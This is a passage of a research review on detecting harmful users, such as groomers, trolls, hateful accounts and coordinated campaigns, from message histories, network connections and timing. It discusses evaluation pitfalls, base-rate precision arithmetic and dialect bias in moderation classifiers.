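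The best version caught 96% of grooming segments, with 82% precision, in a test where 11% of the segments were grooming. It typically flagged complete grooming chats, which averaged about 2,000 messages, after only 18 messages. This is surprisingly early, given that Vogt and colleagues call the opening phase difficult to detect. In the chats with labelled messages, the twentieth grooming message was typically the 90th message overall.

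The data may partly explain this. All the grooming chats came from Perverted Justice and all the harmless ones from other chat services, so a model could score well by recognising differences between the sources. Adult volunteers played the children in the grooming chats, and few of the harmless chats were between people who knew each other well. The researchers had no complete harmless chats, so they could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm over months of friendly conversation. They say the system isn't ready for real use.

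Roblox's Sentinel, by contrast, has been in use since late 2024. It collects chat in one-minute snapshots and discards messages that resemble neither its safe examples nor its harmful ones. It has only 13,000 harmful examples, which is few for a platform where people send about six billion messages a day.

Skewness alone can't separate some risky users from safe ones in Sentinel. Someone whose messages were half risky and half harmless would have a skewness of 0, the same as Carla, whose messages were all fairly safe. Roblox also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful collection, which should catch the riskier user. Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, then review the flagged cases.

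Roblox reports that in the first half of 2025 Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports of potential child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It attributes 35% of the cases it detected to this approach and says it found many of them before any user had complained. These results suggest that reading a user's messages together catches people whom message-by-message filters miss.

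But Roblox doesn't give a miss rate. The other 65% of cases were found in some other way, and we can't tell whether Sentinel had missed those users or hadn't flagged them yet. Roblox also doesn't say how many flagged users its analysts cleared. The company had reason to present the system favourably. It was facing lawsuits that accused it of failing to protect children, according to The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025).

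The analysts' decisions feed back into Sentinel's collections, which helps it keep up with new tactics, but it can only learn from cases that somebody has noticed. If Sentinel, the other filters and the child all miss a groomer's approach, no example of it will reach the harmful collection.

### Language models as readers of whole histories

A language model can take in hundreds of messages at once, so it could in principle spot the man who claims to be 14 in one chat and 17 in another. But it may not give every message enough attention. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments into prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and asked three models to list the harmful ones.

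When given one sentence at a time, the models found 70% to 98% of the harmful ones, depending on the model and the collection, but they also flagged many harmless sentences. They found a smaller share in long prompts, and that share fell as the prompts grew. They performed best when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful, and they detected explicit harm more consistently than implicit harm. A long history with a few subtly harmful messages is therefore close to the worst case for these models.

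These were small open models, far behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models probably miss less. The sentences were also in random order, so the models could not use the flow of a conversation, which is the main reason to give them a whole history. A platform would still be wise to test whether its model finds three bad messages among 3,000 before relying on it.

Some researchers train models directly on users' message histories. *X-Troll* (2025) describes a system that classifies accounts as state-sponsored trolls, which are accounts that take part in a government's influence campaigns. It adds four small trained modules to a language model. Three deal with evaluative language, the presence of propaganda and specific manipulation techniques, and the fourth learns whatever else distinguishes trolls. The system also picks out a few words from the account's posts as reasons for its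 classification, which a moderator can check. It would find very few such words in an account that has so far posted only about night shifts and the weather.

Histories can also show change, which an average over time conceals. *Unifying the Extremes* (2025) tracked extremism scores for 82 people over the 12 months before they joined an online forum for incels, a community of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Their average score rose as the date approached and then levelled off, while scores for general Reddit users stayed flat. Reading over time therefore has an advantage, at least for people whose views show in their posts. But the outcome measured was joining a forum, and most people who join one may never hurt anybody. The average could also have risen even if many of the 82 people's individual scores did not change.

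In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) propose tracking people's statements over time. They report that their system correctly detected attitudes associated with extremism 81% of the time and terrorism 97% of the time. They tested it on 839 Wikiquote quotations from terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians. People collect quotations that are striking, so a terrorist's page is likely to contain his views on violence and unlikely to contain his everyday messages. These accuracy figures may not hold for ordinary message histories, which consist mostly of everyday messages.

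The way users are labeled can also rule out misses in advance. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) compared 70 known trolls in Korean news comments with users judged harmless. To find the harmless users, three readers reviewed 20 comments by each of 100 people who had commented on the same articles. A person counted as a non-troll only if all three readers agreed that none of the 20 comments looked like trolling. 81 people passed, and the study dropped the other 19, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be on a real site.

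This is a careful way to exclude obvious trolls, but it can miss quiet ones. If one in 20 of a troll's comments gives them away, a random sample of 20 will contain none of those comments about 36% of the time. A troll who never writes a suspicious comment will always pass. The classifier then learns from that person's history as an example of harmless writing, and when it later clears someone similar, the test counts this as correct. The Korean system uses behaviour as well as text, and *Beyond Content* (2026) examines whether an account's public actions alone are enough to identify a troll.

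## What do connections and behaviour reveal that text does not?

Platforms also know whom each user follows, shares and replies to, and when. This information can expose harmful users who write innocuously, if they associate with people who write harmful posts or act together with other accounts. It is little use against someone like Dana, who worked alone when she cheated her buyers. It also creates a new kind of false alarm, in which a detector flags a user because of what other people wrote.

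### Hateful users on Twitter

A Twitter user once replied "Timesup, yall getting w should have happened long ago" to a tweet that mentioned the Holocaust. The reply contains no slur or named target. But the user's profile displayed white-supremacist imagery, and anyone who saw it alongside the earlier tweet would recognise the reply as a call for violence. Horta Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* to argue for judging whole users instead of single tweets.

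The researchers collected 100,386 users, up to 200 tweets from each, and the 2.3 million retweet links between them. A random sample would have contained very few hateful people, so they used the network to choose whose profiles to label. They gave a score of 1 to everyone who had used any of 23 terms that appear mostly in hate speech, such as "white genocide", and 0 to everyone else. Then they twice replaced each person's score with the average of that score and the scores of everyone the person had retweeted. Someone who had never used the terms but had retweeted only four people, all of whom had, would score 0.8 after the first round. They divided the final scores into four bands and picked up to 1,500 users from each.

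Crowd workers then read the profiles of 4,972 users and judged 544 of them hateful. In this study, users counted as hateful if their accounts endorsed insults to a group or supported ideas associated with hate groups.

The hateful users swore more than the others, but they used fewer words about hate, anger, violence and terrorism, and more about love and work. A detector that counted angry words would have ranked many of them as safer than average. About 41% of the hateful users' retweets were of other users labelled hateful, compared with 3% of normal users' retweets.

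The paper describes hateful users as 71 times more likely to retweet one another. That figure seems to come from comparing the 41% with the labelled hateful users' share of the whole network, even though 95% of the network was unlabelled. Comparing hateful users with normal ones gives a ratio of about 15, still very large.

### How a graph model uses a person's neighbours

A graph here is a set of points joined by lines, where each point is a user and each line is a retweet. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017).

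1. Describe each user with a list of numbers. In the Twitter study, this was the average embedding of all the words in the user's tweets, with or without figures for activity and position in the network.
2. For each user, take a sample of neighbours and combine their lists into one, for example by averaging.
3. Put the user's own list and the neighbours' list side by side, and use trained weights to turn them into a new list.
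4. Repeat. The neighbours' lists now contain information about *their* neighbours, so the second round brings in people two steps away.

In symbols, one round is

new h(v) = σ(W · [h(v), average of h(u) over v's neighbours u])

where h(v) is the list for user v, W is the set of weights that the model learns from labelled users, and σ is a simple function that lets it learn more than straight-line relationships. A classifier then turns the final list into a score.

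Suppose we shrink each list to a single number, a text score for hatefulness, and give equal weight to a user's own score and the average score of the people they retweet. Ivan and Julia, two invented users, write almost identically and both score 0.2. The people Ivan retweets average 0.8, so his new score is 0.50. The people Julia retweets average 0.1, so hers is 0.15. The graph model can therefore separate two users whom a text-only detector can't tell apart. It uses the neighbours' tweets, so nobody has to label the neighbours.

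### Where the improvement came from

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared GraphSAGE with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that classifies each user separately. They also tested both methods on predicting which accounts Twitter would suspend.

| Method | Information used | AUC, hateful users | F1, hateful users | AUC, suspended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Text | 88.4% | 0.52 | 87.0% |
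| Boosted trees | Text, activity and network position | 88.4% | 0.52 | 88.6% |
| GraphSAGE | Text, for users and their neighbours | 94.9% | 0.66 | 93.3% |
| GraphSAGE | Text, activity and network position, for users and their neighbours | 95.4% | 0.67 | 93.3% |

The trees' AUC for hateful users was the same with text alone as with text plus measures of activity and network position, such as tweeting frequency, follower count and centrality. The improvement came from knowing who a user's neighbours were and what those neighbours wrote.

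In Cheng's study of banned commenters, by contrast, adding activity to text clearly improved the predictions. The labels may explain the difference, because moderators ban people partly for how they behave in discussions, while the crowd workers in the Twitter study judged what an account endorsed.

GraphSAGE's AUC of 95% makes it look better than its F1 score of 0.67 does. It classified 91% of the labelled users correctly, compared with 84% for the text-only trees, but only about 11% of those users were hateful, so a program that called everybody normal would have been right 89% of the time. We can estimate from the accuracy and F1 scores that GraphSAGE found about 84% of the hateful users with a precision of about 56%, while the trees found about 77% with a precision of 39%. The graph model therefore missed about a third fewer hateful users and raised far fewer false alarms, but crowd workers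 had judged more than four in ten of the people it flagged to be normal.

The text-only method was also fairly weak. It averaged the embeddings of every word in 200 tweets, so one reply to a tweet about the Holocaust would barely change the result. A current language model that read the whole profile, including the tweets the user was replying to, might close some of the gap.

### Did the sample favour the graph model?

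The researchers chose whom to label by position in the retweet network, then tested a model that uses that network, which probably made the model look better than it would on a random sample. Taking similar numbers from each band overrepresents people at the extremes, whose connections are most informative, and leaves out most of the hateful users with harmless connections. If the lowest band contained 90,000 people and 900 of them (1%) were hateful, a sample of 1,500 would include only about 15 of the hateful users. Mishra and colleagues similarly warn that sampling abusive comments only from people who are close together in a network can make social ties look more useful than they are.

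Position and label can match closely in such a sample. In a later study, *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2021) used a similar procedure to choose users of Gab, a loosely moderated network popular with the far right. Readers judged 90% of the users in the top tier hateful, and 21% of those in the bottom tier. A detector could have classified these users quite well just by identifying their tier.

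The suspended accounts in Horta Ribeiro's data suggest that sampling is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The researchers compared all 668 of them with randomly chosen users, so the selection procedure could not have favoured the graph model, yet its AUC was still 93%, against 87% for text alone. This shows that connections help to predict suspension, but suspension is only a loose proxy for hate, because Twitter didn't say why it had suspended these accounts and most of its suspensions are for spam. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that spammers seldom get retweeted and so seldom appear in their data.

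### When the neighbours correct the text

Das and colleagues examined the individual users that a text-only detector missed. They labelled 798 Gab users, 423 of them as hateful. A user counted as hateful if two experienced readers thought the account endorsed attacks on people for traits such as race or religion. They also reused Horta Ribeiro's Twitter data. Their best graph model, AGNN, learns to give some neighbours more weight than others.

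They picked up to 20 users whom AGNN had correctly classified as hateful and the best text model had missed. Only about 2% of these users' posts contained a word from a list of hateful terms, compared with 5% for hateful users the text model caught. The text model had relied on words like "girlfriend" and "pack". But on average, seven of the ten neighbours who most influenced AGNN's decision were hateful. Like the harmful users whom Sanchez Viera and Khoury's detectors missed, these users wrote in ordinary language, but AGNN could identify them from their connections.

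In another experiment, Das and colleagues replaced the text data of hateful Gab users with the average for harmless users but left their connections unchanged. With only those connections to distinguish them from harmless users, AGNN still recognised 51% of the hateful users it had caught before.

In the reverse experiment, harmless users received the average text of hateful ones, and AGNN then cleared only 7% of those it had cleared before. Harmless connections did very little to protect people whose writing resembled that of hateful users.

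Connections helped slightly more when labels were scarce. With 5% of the labelled Gab users for training, AGNN scored 0.79 and the best text model 0.73 on an F1 score averaged over hateful and harmless users. With 80%, the scores were 0.83 and 0.78. AGNN also did better when the models were trained on Gab and tested on Twitter. There, 58% of the users it flagged were hateful, against 22% for the text model, and it caught slightly more of the hateful users. When the models were trained on Twitter and tested on Gab, they did about equally well overall.

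### Counting followers is not enough

Researchers use "network features" to mean very different kinds of information. In *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* (Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck, 2018), it means only how many people a user follows and how many follow them. Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck classified tweets, not users, as hateful or not in English, Portuguese and German. Adding the two counts to the text raised the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.84 in English and from 0.79 to 0.81 in Portuguese, and made no difference in German. Adding gender, activity and profile settings as well raised the English score to 0.86 but cancelled the improvement in Portuguese.

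Even the English result may be overstated. Just 539 people wrote all 4,968 hateful English tweets. If the same person's tweets appeared in both the training and test data, a classifier could learn to recognise that person by an unusual follower count.

Knowing who the followers were was more useful. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment on the same English tweets in which a map of who followed whom raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83 for sexist tweets and from 0.72 to 0.75 for racist ones. A list of someone's followers may reveal far more about them than the number of followers, which reveals almost nothing. The same small group of authors could have inflated this result too.

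In *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media* (Chatzakou, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers read short runs of tweets and sorted 1,303 Twitter users into bullies, aggressors, spammers and normal users. An aggressor had posted at least one tweet meant to insult or hurt someone, and a bully had done so repeatedly on the same topic. Neither group used hate words or curses significantly more than normal users, and the bullies showed no more anger. The three most informative features for telling the groups apart were the number of accounts a person followed, how often follows were mutual, and the number of followers.

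But these features partly distinguished spammers from other users. When Chatzakou and colleagues removed spammers and combined bullies with aggressors, account age became the most informative feature, followed by the time between posts, and mutual follows dropped out of the top twelve.

The study contained only 58 bullies and 43 aggressors, and 95% of them came from tweets about Gamergate, a harassment campaign over women in video games. A detector trained on this data could learn to recognise Gamergate's well-connected community instead of bullying. Even with all the useful features, the method with the best overall balance caught 51% of the bullies and 12% of the aggressors.

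A paper with "graph" in its title may not use social information. *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (Chen and Yu, 2025) reports that a graph model beat twelve language models at finding uncivil Wikipedia comments. But the model's graph links comments with similar wording, so the method still uses only text.

### Accounts that act together

An influence campaign may run a fake account for a nurse in Ohio who posts only about night shifts and the weather. If 50 other accounts always post within seconds of hers, the timing reveals coordination that the text doesn't. In this kind of research, an account is harmful if it secretly acts with others to mislead people, whatever it writes. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes the method as looking for an abnormal degree of consistency within a group.

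Suppose two unrelated accounts each post ten times a day, at random minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so we'd expect them to post in the same minute 10 × 10 / 1,440, or about 0.07, times a day, which is about twice a month. If two accounts posting at this rate share the same minute for 200 of their 300 posts in a month, they are almost certainly connected. Real people post more in the evening and react to the same news, so a real detector has to allow for more than two coincidences a month. The same reasoning works for shared links, retweets or identical videos.

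*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used synchronised posting to find several clusters of accounts. TikTok had since suspended the accounts in one cluster. Other clusters included an apparent marketing campaign and accounts that appealed for donations to families in Gaza. Some of the accounts asking for donations reused the same PayPal links. Appeals for donations are innocuous writing, much like Dana's adverts, and the repeated links were far better evidence than the wording.

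Some coordination involves no text. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) mentions accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked posts to manipulate a platform's ranking. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 people. The bots could look normal individually, but they posted and interacted very much like one another, and tended to change topics more than people did.

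*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which produced 495 million posts in less than two years. It notes that some scholars argue that classifiers trained on the features of single accounts or tweets are poorly suited to detecting such coordination, because the evidence lies in the similarities between accounts.

But fans, charities and protesters also post together, so coordination doesn't prove bad intent. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), one extremely coordinated community was made up of protesting activists, whom a detector based on coordination alone would have flagged as malicious. Another community was among the least coordinated, but its more coordinated members spread more propaganda, which the researchers took as a sign of malice. *On the Detection of Disinformation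 Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that its classifier's precision dropped sharply when it mistook legitimate communities, or many people reacting to the same event, for influence campaigns.

A moderator usually can't tell a campaign from a protest without looking at what the accounts say or who runs them. Timing is therefore better for finding groups to investigate than for deciding what to do about them.

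### Less data to check

Researchers have found connections harder to collect than text. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could see whom a user had retweeted but not everyone who had retweeted the user. Chatzakou and colleagues could download only 5,000 user IDs every 15 minutes.

Access has since become worse. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Meta and TikTok offer research access, but they cap requests and forbid researchers from combining the data with outside sources without permission (*Platforms' Research API Data Access*, 2026).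 The limit on combining data makes it hard to follow a campaign or a scammer from one platform to another.

The graph studies of hateful and bullying users described here use data from 2016 to 2018, and both 2026 studies of manipulation by coordinated accounts and bots used data that others had already labelled. Old data is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show whether a method still works on people who have changed their tactics. Researchers also can't study the worst cases when platforms withhold posts that broke the rules. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that studies without such posts will underestimate the amount of harmful content.

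The study of Chinese-language accounts, with data up to March 2026, shows that large projects are still possible. Access to X may also improve in Europe. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers data and allowed six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). For now, only the platforms can run these methods on their full, current networks, and outsiders mostly can't check the results.

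### Harmful users with harmless connections

A graph model can miss people whose connections are as ordinary as their writing. Das's text model caught some hateful users whom the graph model, AGNN, missed. On average, six of these users' ten most influential neighbours were not hateful. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their method is also less useful for isolated users. Dana's connections are all camera collectors, so a graph model would probably lower her score. Similarly, a groomer may be connected mainly to children and their friends.

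People can also choose their connections to look harmless. Suppose a user follows ten hateful accounts whose scores average 0.8, then spends a few minutes following 40 ordinary ones that average 0.1. The neighbours' average falls from 0.8 to 0.24. AGNN's unequal weights might resist this better than a simple average, but the published experiments don't test it.

New accounts have few or no connections, so a graph model has little to use except the user's own text. The studies mostly avoided such accounts. Das and colleagues left out Gab users with fewer than ten posts, and Chatzakou and colleagues left out people who had tweeted fewer than five times in three months. Yet Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that hateful users tended to have newer accounts, possibly because Twitter kept banning the old ones. Moderators would especially like to recognise people who return after a ban, but those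 people start again with no connections.

### Guilt by association

Connections can also make harmless users look harmful. A historian of fascism, a journalist, a campaigner against racism or an extremist's worried brother may follow hundreds of extremists. In a graph of who follows whom, they all look like members of the group. If they also quote its slogans to condemn them, their text and connections both wrongly suggest that they belong to it.

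Retweets are better evidence of agreement than follows, but still ambiguous. *Antagonism also Flows through Retweets* (2017) describes people who share posts they strongly disagree with to show how foolish their opponents are. This seems to be the exception. *Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?* (2014) found that retweets mostly signal agreement, and that about half of the 384 accounts it found with a disclaimer about endorsement belonged to people in the media. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), users who spread political posts rarely retweeted influencers on the other side, less than 1% of the time on the left and 3% on the right. A retweet graph will therefore classify most people correctly, but many of its mistakes will be about people who report on hate or argue against it.

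*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often selecting users by their activity goes wrong. For an experiment in Nigeria, the researchers selected users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that software rated as ethnic hate. They read 50 of these accounts, chosen at random, and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. The remaining fifth may include people selected because the software misread posts, and people who shared a post for reasons other than hate. That error rate may be acceptable for an experiment that shows people messages from celebrities, but it would be much harder to justify banning people on the same basis.

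Knowing someone's community can also prevent false alarms. *GASTON* (2026), which describes a model that combines text with network information, notes that text-only detectors misclassify slurs that members of a group have reclaimed and use supportively. Mishra and colleagues prefer using social information in this way, to help explain what a user wrote, rather than to label users or whole communities as abusive. They also warn that people who notice a system is quick to condemn a particular community may exploit this by reporting that community's harmless comments.

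Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also worry that their method could lead a platform to suspend people for "contextual" factors rather than for anything specific they wrote, and they suggest using it as a first step before people or more specialised methods assess the user. That assessment would be easy for the user who wrote the Holocaust reply, because they chose both the imagery on their profile and the tweet to answer. It would be much harder for Ivan, because the whole difference between his score and Julia's came from other people's tweets. A moderator who opened his profile might find that he had retweeted some unpleasant people and had written nothing that broke a rule.

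## How many innocent users would be flagged, and how would a platform know whom it missed?

Most users never do the kind of harm a platform is looking for, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag far more innocent people than harmful ones. It misses fewer people than it wrongly flags, but the misses are harder to count because moderators seldom investigate anyone it didn't flag.

### How rare are harmful users?

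In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2023), Kumar, Hancock and colleagues ran Perspective API on English Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They called an account abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for "severe toxicity". 929,000 accounts met that definition, or 3.1% of all accounts that commented.

These accounts, which produced Reddit's severe toxicity, were a small share of its users but wrote a third of all its comments. Only about one in 40 of their comments was toxic, and most of them were active users who were usually civil. In an earlier version of the study, *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the abusive accounts into three groups. "Occasional abusers", whose comments were typically 2.4% toxic, made up 72% of the sorted accounts and wrote about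 70% of the toxic comments. "Serial abusers", whose comments were typically 18% toxic, made up 4.3% of the accounts and wrote only 3.1% of the toxic comments, because they posted so little.

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) described Kumar's measure of toxicity to people in three American surveys and asked them to guess the share of abusive accounts. The average guess was about 43%. In one survey, people also had to pick out the comments that the classifier would call toxic. They did this accurately, so they understood the definition, but they still guessed 45%.

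The share of accounts counted as abusive depends heavily on the cut-off. When Lee and colleagues lowered it from 0.9 to 0.8, the share rose from 3.1% to 13.9%, and at 0.5 it reached 33.1%. Many of the extra accounts were probably false alarms. Kumar's team read samples of comments from accounts with nothing above 0.9, and judged only 19% to 29% of the comments above the lower cut-offs to be toxic. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross community redditors* found that 13% of users published toxic comments and 16% published toxic posts.

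The strict cut-off has the opposite problem and misses most toxic comments. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 16,000 Reddit comments that people had rated for toxicity, and reported a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.02, which imply that it caught only about 1% of the comments that raters considered at least moderately toxic. They chose it because they wanted to study toxicity they could be confident about. But this means the 3.1% figure counts only the users whom a very strict filter flagged, and it doesn't include anyone who did harm politely.

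### What rarity does to precision

Precision, the share of flagged users who are harmful, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all users the detector correctly flags, and the last term is the share it flags by mistake. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

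| Harmful users | Caught | Missed | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,000 (3.1%) | 24,800 | 6,200 | 48,450 | 34% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 80 | 20 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and in every row it flags nearly 50,000 innocent people. If 1% of users are harmful, about six in seven flagged people are innocent. If only 100 users are dangerous, the detector flags more than 600 innocent people for each dangerous one it catches. For half the flags in that last row to be correct, the platform would need a specificity of about 99.992%.

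Moving the cut-off to flag fewer harmless users means missing more harmful ones, and vice versa. The next table assumes that 1% of users are harmful and that the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Specificity at the cut-off | Caught | Missed | Innocent users flagged | Precision | Precision if only 100 users are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9,500 | 500 | 198,000 | 4.6% | 0.05% |
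| 95% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% | 0.16% |
| 99% | 5,640 | 4,360 | 9,900 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 2,730 | 7,270 | 990 | 73% | 2.7% |

A platform has to miss about 55% of harmful users to ensure that half of the users it flags are actually harmful. At the strictest cut-off in the table, nearly three quarters of flagged users are harmful, but the platform also misses nearly three quarters of all harmful users. Even at that cut-off, most users flagged for the rarest harms are innocent.

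The accuracy assumed in these tables is optimistic, because a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an AUC of about 96% under the same assumptions. In Cheng's study of banned commenters, the text-only method that learned from word pairs had an AUC of 65% to 72%. With an AUC of 70% and a cut-off that gives 95% specificity, a detector would catch about 1,800 of the 10,000 harmful users and miss 8,200. It would still flag 49,500 innocent people, so its precision would be under 4%.

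An older argument about lie detectors used the same arithmetic. American agencies give their own staff polygraph tests to look for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 employees, of whom 20 are serious security violators. A test with an AUC of 90%, which the council thought optimistic for a polygraph, could catch 16 of the 20, but about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail.

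The council also compared screening with criminal investigation. Suppose a less accurate test catches half of the guilty. If the police give it to suspects who already have a 50% chance of being guilty, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If an agency gives it to a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is a spy, someone who fails has a 0.4% chance of being one. Similarly, a text detector would be much more useful to a moderator who already had a complaint about a user than to one scanning the whole platform.

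Passing a test can also give false reassurance. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among officials that passing the polygraph "cleared" someone, and warned that this could lead agencies to relax other precautions. In the example with 100 dangerous users, an unflagged user has about a 1 in 47,500 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the test, so the user was already 99.99% likely to be harmless. A low score adds almost no reassurance about someone like Dana, the courteous fraudster, because the detector would have cleared her anyway.

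### Rarity in a real sample of tweets

Most tests don't reveal this problem because their data contain a far higher share of harmful examples than a platform would. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 240,000 random tweets from one day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people judged whether each tweet attacked or threatened someone over a characteristic such as religion or gender, and on average 0.7% did.

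The researchers tested publicly available detectors using average precision, which summarises precision across every cut-off. The detectors averaged 87% on a set of artificial test sentences, 40% on existing academic collections and 9% on the random tweets. The rarity of hate speech only partly explains the low scores. The academic collections also contained too little political hate, and the detectors often misclassified ordinary insults as hate speech or flagged people who were quoting it.

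If moderators read the 1% of tweets that the best detector ranked highest, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most of the languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day in English alone. These results are for messages, not users. A platform's own system may do better, because the models tested were small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Tonneau and colleagues also point out that platforms have information the researchers lacked, such as users' histories and connections.

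### Six school shooters

The most striking claim for screening people by their writing comes from *Profiling School Shooters* (Neuman, Assaf and colleagues, 2015), which compared texts by six school shooters with the blogs of 6,056 young men. The study reduced each text to its most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives, ten of each, and measured how close in meaning these 30 words were to 13 short lists, such as "revengeful, vengeful, vindictive" for revenge and "arrogant, manipulative, egocentric, insensitive" for narcissism.

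Three statistical models used the 13 measurements to rank the texts by how likely each was to be a shooter's. When the researchers averaged the three rankings, the six shooters' texts came 1st, 19th, 56th, 161st, 209th and 210th. An expert reading from the top would need to read only 210 of the 6,062 texts to find all six, or 3.5%, which the paper rounds to 3%. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite the result as an example of the profiling they want threat assessors to treat with caution.

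In a population of 10 million, 3.5% is about 346,000 people. A psychologist who spent ten minutes on each would need roughly 30 years of full-time work. Nearly everyone on the list would be innocent, and the psychologist would have no obvious way to recognise the exceptions, since most angry young men who write about humiliation never shoot anyone.

Even the 3.5% is optimistic. The researchers knew who the shooters were, so they could stop at the 210th text. A school wouldn't know where to stop, and if it had stopped at 200 it would have missed two of the six. One of the three models also seems to have ranked the same texts it was fitted to, which could inflate its results, given 13 measurements and only six shooters.

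The choice of texts is a deeper problem. The shooters' texts included a manifesto and suicide notes, and the researchers compared them with ordinary blogs. That comparison doesn't show whether the program could pick out a future shooter's blog from other people's. The study also couldn't include shooters who left no writing, and nobody knows how the program would have ranked one who wrote only about football. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is very small and the rate of false alarms unknown, but they still imagine schools scanning teenagers' social media pages with their parents' permission.

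### Whose writing sets off false alarms?

Detectors learn to recognise harm from labelled text, so the 49,500 innocent people in the example would disproportionately be those whose ordinary speech resembles the text labelled harmful.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews two 2019 studies of dialect bias. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections and found a bias against the dialect in all five. Some of this bias came from the people who labelled the data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect.

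A 2021 study found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens use mock insults to be friendly. In another test that year, four hate-speech models correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur. The same models classified nearly all harmless swearing correctly, perhaps because their training data contained plenty of it. So a good modern classifier might not flag someone who swears at a printer, but still flag someone who uses a reclaimed slur affectionately.

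The bias against dialect hasn't gone away. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a popular open toxicity model and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Ghimire argues that the cut-off does more damage than the score, because people choose it and it looks neutral. Suppose harmless users of two dialects have average scores of 0.20 and 0.30, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. A cut-off of 0.40 flags 2.3% of the first group and 16% of the second, seven times as many. A cut-off of 0.50 flags 0.13% and 2.3%. The higher cut-off reduces false alarms in both groups, but members of the second group are now 17 times as likely to be flagged as members of the first.

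Longer histories don't help here, because overrating someone's dialect is a bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

Language models also react to dialect, though not always with more suspicion. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 described African Americans favorably when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. In a separate study, three models answered less accurately, refused more often and were more condescending when a short biography said the user had limited English.

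Haq and Saldías found the reverse for refusals in their own experiment, which collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. The models almost never refused instructions written in African American or Singaporean English, but they refused more often when the instructions were in standard English with a stated identity such as "I'm Black Male". The experiment used a single imitation of each dialect, so the result may not hold for real speakers. All three studies also tested how chatbots treat people, which is only indirect evidence of how the same models would judge people if used as moderators.

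Sabadin and colleagues tested moderation directly, with five open systems and 11 languages. The test sentences came in similar-looking harmful and harmless versions, and the researchers compared each system with individual native speakers. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew. (Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety software, and they favour detecting what a message does over which words it uses. They didn't test whether that would work better.)

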